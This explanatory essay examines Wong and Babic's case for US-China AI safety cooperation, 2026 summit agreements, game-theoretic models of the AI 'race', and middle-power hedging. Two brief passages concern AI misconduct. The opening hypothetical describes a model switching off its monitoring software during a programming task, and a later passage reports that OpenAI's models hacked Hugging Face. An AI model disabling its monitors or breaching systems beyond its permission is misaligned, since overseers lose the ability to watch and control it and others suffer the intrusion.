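Whether a company can warn others about a risk and still protect its secrets depends on how much detail the warning contains. Suppose an American company finds that an unreleased model switches off its monitoring software during a long programming task. The company could tell Chinese developers what the model did and what sort of task it was doing, so that they could look for the same behaviour. That would reveal little about how to build the model. But if the Chinese developers could not reproduce the problem,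 they would ask for the prompts, the tools the model had and perhaps the training method. Each answer would make the warning more useful but reveal more of what the company wants to keep secret. Wong did not say how much detail the committee's warnings should contain.

The two sides may also want different things from such a committee. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That view may help persuade sceptics in Washington to support talks, but it also gives Chinese participants a reason to say less. Wong called the three proposals "relatively straightforward", which is fair for university exchanges but not for sharing warnings about secret models.

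### What the two governments did

Within months, the two governments adopted measures similar to parts of Wong's plan. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, they first discussed AI in their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that week, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

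The Washington summit turned this into a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the AI dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought its working-level contacts could help stop problems from escalating.

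The incident channel resembles Wong's idea of pooling warnings, but it would probably come into use later, because it is for serious incidents and Wong wanted scientists to report worrying behaviour before anyone came to harm. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as serious. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the public terms do not make clear whether the United States would have to tell China about such a case.

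*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be a partial counterpart to Wong's shared indicators. Each government could learn from the other's tests and still decide for itself which models are too dangerous. Wong wanted a committee to write common guidelines, which would make it harder for either government to excuse its own companies.

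Joint action against malicious users looks further away. Wong assumed that both governments would fear the same attackers. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If a criminal in a third country attacks an American hospital with a Chinese model, Washington may blame the model's developer while Beijing blames the criminal. They would have to resolve that dispute before acting together. Wong's third proposal, academic exchange, was not among the AI measures the two governments announced in September.

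The clearest match is with the 2024 article. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), records Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military commitment. Neither account explains how one side could check that the other was keeping the promise.

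Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

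Others were making suggestions similar to Wong's, so the overlap does not show that officials were following Wong's advice. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called at the United Nations Security Council for international reporting of AI incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. Wong says little about verification in the three proposals, though pooled test results would need it, since a government could leave out its worst results.

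Wong had been more cautious on China-US Focus in April, six weeks before the article on extinction, predicting that cooperation between Trump and Xi would probably stay narrow and short-term because the two countries deeply distrust each other. So far the AI agreements fit that forecast better than they fit the June proposals.

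## Is AI a race? The argument with Boris Babic and the case against it

Two governments that distrust each other will share safety research only if both expect to gain. Wong and Boris Babic think the United States and China would both gain, and that people miss this because they describe the two countries' competition over AI as a race. Wong and Babic set out this view in a short book, *Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, and in articles and talks based on it.

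### The book with Babic

Babic holds posts in philosophy, data science and law, according to the HKU Department of Philosophy's *Full-time Teaching Staff*. On CIGI's podcast, Babic recalled practising intellectual property law and then, around 2019, meeting computer scientists at Caltech who wanted to make algorithms' decisions fair. When they constrained an algorithm to satisfy one definition of fairness, its decisions were unfair by another. On the podcast, Babic explained the game theory and left Wong to discuss the smaller states.

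The book belongs to Cambridge Elements, Cambridge University Press's collection of short academic books. Herman Cappelen, a colleague of both authors, edits the collection's series on philosophy and AI. Babic and Wong argue that AI and international tension make each other more dangerous, and add the account of shared responsibility described earlier. According to HDFF's *Book Talk by Dr. Brian Wong, Faculty of Political Science, Chulalongkorn University*, Wong called AI a "risk multiplier" at a talk in Bangkok. It makes manipulation easier, speeds up escalation and gives small armed groups abilities that only states used to have.

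Sources date the book to 2026 but differ on the month. FCCT's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand, advertised a book launch for 25 February. On 28 April, AI & Humanity Lab's *AI Governance Workshop* (2026) still described the book as forthcoming, while CIGI's hosts called it recently published. No review seems to have appeared yet, so the critics discussed below were arguing about AI competition in general rather than responding to Babic and Wong.

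### From a race to a stag hunt

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026), a Fortune essay adapted from the book, is the most complete short statement of the argument. It appeared in January, a few weeks after Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of each sale. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused Trump of selling out national security. Babic and Wong saw the criticism as another sign that Americans assumed any gain for China was a loss for the United States.

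They define a race by what the players are competing for. It must be rivalrous, meaning the two sides cannot both enjoy it, and non-excludable, meaning neither side can easily keep the other away from it. Fish in the open sea are both. Two fleets cannot catch the same fish and neither can keep the other out of the water, so each tries to get there first. A film on a streaming service is neither, because a million people can watch it at once and the company can shut out anyone who hasn't paid.

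Babic and Wong think AI models are more like the film. A developer can exclude people, as OpenAI did in China. But one person's use of a model does not prevent another's, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them. They concede that each extra user consumes some energy and data.

The DeepSeek example undermines half of this claim. Once a developer releases a model for download, it can no longer keep anyone from using it, so open models are neither rivalrous nor excludable. Chips are both, because a chip in a Chinese data centre cannot also run in Texas and a government can block its sale. Export controls apply mainly to chips, so we cannot judge whether they are wise by classifying models.

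A bigger problem is that two sides can use the same thing and still compete over the advantage it gives. Two navies could run the same submarine-tracking model without slowing each other down, but each would value it far more if the other didn't have it.

Babic and Wong nevertheless conclude that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone hunts rabbits, because in either case no hunter gains by switching alone. In the essay, the stag represents both preventing shared disasters, such as a military escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other, and profiting from developing AI together.

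In the essay, they contrast the stag hunt with the car game in *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. On the podcast, they contrasted it with the space race, which had a clear finish and a known prize. Babic thinks AI has neither, and that it has fewer secrets than nuclear weapons because researchers have long understood the underlying mathematics.

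As an example of race thinking, Babic cited an announcement by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, that it would reject papers from institutions on a US restricted list, many of which are in China. The conference faced a backlash, and Babic did not know whether it would keep the rule. Babic argued that an American conference that turns away foreign research deprives Americans of knowledge that others were offering them for free.

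That is a good argument against the rule, but supporters of export controls can accept it, because they need not believe that AI has a finishing line either. The more serious alternative to the stag hunt is the prisoner's dilemma, which Babic also rejected on the podcast. The two games can differ by a single number in their payoffs.

### The game with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Babic and Wong. Each country can cooperate on AI or go alone, and the table shows each country's own gain.

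| | The other country cooperates | The other country goes alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Go alone | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country cooperates. Cooperating gains 4*p* on average, and going alone always gains 3. Cooperation is worthwhile only if 4*p* is greater than 3, so each country must think the other more than 75% likely to cooperate. Two governments could both prefer cooperation and still go alone because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

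If the gain from going alone against a cooperator rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a country that keeps its advances secret can use them to dominate one that shares, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country cooperates, going alone gains 5 and cooperating gains 4. If the other country goes alone, going alone gains 3 and cooperating gains 0. Going alone is better in both cases, however trustworthy the other side is, so both countries end up with 3 when they could have had 4. Trust alone cannot solve this. The countries would need to change the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties.

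In intermediate cases, such as when going alone against a cooperator gains 3.5, the game is still a stag hunt, but each country must now be about 86% sure that the other will cooperate before it does the same. So even a modest advantage from getting ahead makes cooperation harder.

The word "race" might itself affect whether governments cooperate. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported on a collection of essays from a Cambridge University project, whose contributors warned that the race framing can become self-fulfilling. In the original game, a government that thinks its rival is 80% likely to cooperate should cooperate. If talk of a race lowers that estimate to 70%, the government should go alone, even though the technology has not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lower estimate would not change the government's best choice.

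Governments can also make cooperation less risky. If a country that cooperated alone gained 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only 50% confident that the other would cooperate, down from 75%. Exchanging methods for testing models, as American officials suggested in November 2026, might reduce the risk in this way, because a country that got little in return would not have given away much.

### How much does a leader gain?

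Supporters of export controls think getting ahead is worth a great deal. Babic and Wong cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei as arguing that the controls are essential to slow China down and ensure the United States wins. They also quote Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, who judged that the controls had "succeeded" by significantly slowing "the growth of China's chipmaking capability".

Babic and Wong reply that cutting off sales has drawbacks, because American households benefit from cheaper electronics and the United States gains influence when other countries depend on its technology. The first point is weak for the H200, which companies install in data centres and households do not buy. The second is stronger, since a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to help Huawei improve. But dependence gives the United States influence only if it might cut off the supply, so the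 second point supports using export controls sparingly rather than giving them up.

Someone can also support the controls and want cooperation on safety, as Amodei does in calling for international incident reporting. They can consistently think that sharing chips is a prisoner's dilemma and sharing warnings about accidents is a stag hunt. Babic and Wong's essay treats AI competition as one game, which makes this position harder to see.

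Hal Brands, an American scholar of international politics, goes further and argues that an American lead would keep the peace. Alnajar, reviewing an eighteen-chapter collection that Brands edited, quotes him as writing that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most kinds of thinking. If Brands is right, an equal partnership with China might make the world more dangerous even if both countries got richer.

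Two of Brands's contributors give reasons to doubt this. Mark Leonard argues that AI will become a commodity, "erasing any first-mover advantage", and Alnajar points out that Brands also expects first movers to be "eventually overtaken". A temporary advantage is a poor basis for stability. Jacquelyn Schneider, drawing on experiments and war games, finds that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to a pre-emptive attack. Her finding is awkward for Brands, because a large lead could make a country overconfident, and for Babic and Wong, whose main example of a harmful mistake is a country that overestimates the threat from its rival.

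Much of this depends on how quickly rivals can copy an advance. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints an essay by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. They describe one camp that expects rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and another that expects catching up to become slower and more expensive. They want a strategy that allows for several possible futures, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary of the essay, also titled *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

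The evidence so far suggests that competitors can quickly imitate leading AI models. *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, finds that open models repeatedly catch up with the leading ones within months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American lead in models alone may not last long. The analysts warn that the pattern may not hold, since leading companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their models cheaply.

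Chips are harder to copy. In *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, Wong (2025) put mainland China's share of world semiconductor output at about 7%. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is only a rough guide to AI computing power. The column also described Southeast Asia as a route for advanced chips to reach China despite US restrictions. Wong took this as evidence that chips were getting past the controls, but it is also evidence that the controls matter, because Chinese buyers would not need this route if they could get enough good chips at home.

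A gap in chips can matter even when the models are equally good. A country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many copies of the same model to search for weaknesses in a rival's software or design the next model. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, which would support Amodei's side.

Wong also replies that the two countries may not want the same thing. In Bangkok, Wong asked whether they were racing to the same destination, since some economies mainly want AI to improve factories and logistics while others want it to automate office work. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the outcome may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country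 puts AI to work across its economy. If so, both countries can gain at once, as they did from electricity. But Mallaby still calls this a race, and factories and militaries can use AI for different purposes and still need the same chips.

On this evidence, Babic and Wong are right about a good part of the competition, especially accident prevention and ordinary commercial uses, where one country's gain does the other little harm. They have not shown this for military AI, hacking or the most advanced chips, where the gain from getting ahead could plausibly be large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

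### More than two players

Wong also objects to the idea that only the United States and China count. In the 2025 column, Wong argued that this leaves out companies and other governments with their own interests. Nvidia's chief executive, for example, wanted to keep selling to China, whatever officials in Washington preferred. In an April 2026 column on Hong Kong, Wong described many middle powers, influential states that are not superpowers, as hedging between the two countries.

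Wong's most detailed example on the podcast was Kenya, which published a national AI strategy in March 2025. Kenyan developers use African data and Swahili to adapt existing models, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini, for work including predicting malnutrition, precision farming and primary healthcare. Kenya is not trying to build a rival to the leading American or Chinese models. Wong thinks Canada and the Gulf states can gain influence by supplying energy for data centres. The Fortune essay also gives the examples of India's supply of engineers and specialised AI work in France and Israel.

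Wong told CIGI that middle powers should try to align on particular issues instead of seeking unity, and he doubted that a declaration signed by almost 200 countries would produce real AI safety. Babic was more cautious, saying that middle powers face a coordination problem even though their interests are closer than they may realise.

Arithmetic supports Wong's preference for small agreements. In the first game above, a country needed to be more than 75% sure of success before cooperating. Suppose a project needs three partners and fails if any of them stays out. If each is 90% likely to join and they decide independently, the chance that all three join is only 73%, so the country should go alone. But if the project needs just one of the three, the chance of success is 94% even when each is only 60% likely to join.

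So adding countries helps with projects that work for whoever joins, such as a shared set of safety tests in Southeast Asian languages, but not with a limit on dangerous models, which would fail if either the United States or China ignored it. Middle powers can persuade and mediate on the risks that worry Wong most, but they cannot replace those two countries.

### Hedging in Southeast Asia

In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) tested the idea on the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Two rival groupings now compete for their support. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. China followed in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 founding members and promised emerging economies easier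 access to AI.

At first, American officials said that Pax Silica members could work with China too. But Reuters later saw a draft letter warning partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Only Singapore and the Philippines had joined from ASEAN by September. Wong and colleagues advised the region not to choose a side, and gave three examples of how to avoid it:

- Malaysia, which handles 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, says its neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.
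- Singapore, short of land and energy, gains influence by setting standards for data centres that others copy.
- Indonesia offers land and power to foreign companies, including a campus in Batam that will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027.

The obvious objection is that all this depends on foreign technology. At Batam, an Australian company will operate American chips on a site that a Singapore-based company helped develop. Indonesia can charge for the land and electricity, but it could not replace the chips if Washington stopped supplying them. According to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Mallaby thinks even Europe will have to follow America's lead. *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics* (Switaj and Ping, 2025), an article about middle powers, describes a "fierce, time-sensitive race" for computing power, data, talent and governance.

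Wong and colleagues themselves supply some of the best evidence for this objection. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals. The department later lifted the order, but it had shown that it could cut off foreign users at will. Wong and colleagues take this as a reason to keep Chinese suppliers available. That is sensible, though it replaces dependence on one country with dependence on two, and it works only while both are willing to sell to countries that buy from the other. The draft letter suggests that Washington might not be willing to do so.

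Dependence matters more for some technologies than for others. If a Kenyan clinic runs an assistant built on a downloaded copy of Llama 3, no foreign government can switch that copy off, although the clinic might lose access to later versions. If the assistant sends questions to Gemini on Google's servers, Google could end the service overnight. The Austrian analysts think states outside the top tier can already get enough AI for their strategic needs without building leading models. A country can therefore be fairly independent if it wants better farm forecasts, but not if it wants the newest models for its armed forces.

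Southeast Asia also has shortages that diplomacy will not fix. According to Wong and colleagues, Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Coal and gas supply about 70% of the electricity in the region's six largest data centre markets, and Indonesia suffered blackouts in mid-2026. In Bangkok, Wong described a "trilemma" in which countries may struggle to have their own AI infrastructure, meet climate goals and grow their economies at the same time. Wong and colleagues conclude that ASEAN states must build their own abilities if they want hedging to be more than opportunism. They think building these abilities matters far more than hedging for Cambodia and Laos, which have trouble keeping any AI specialists.
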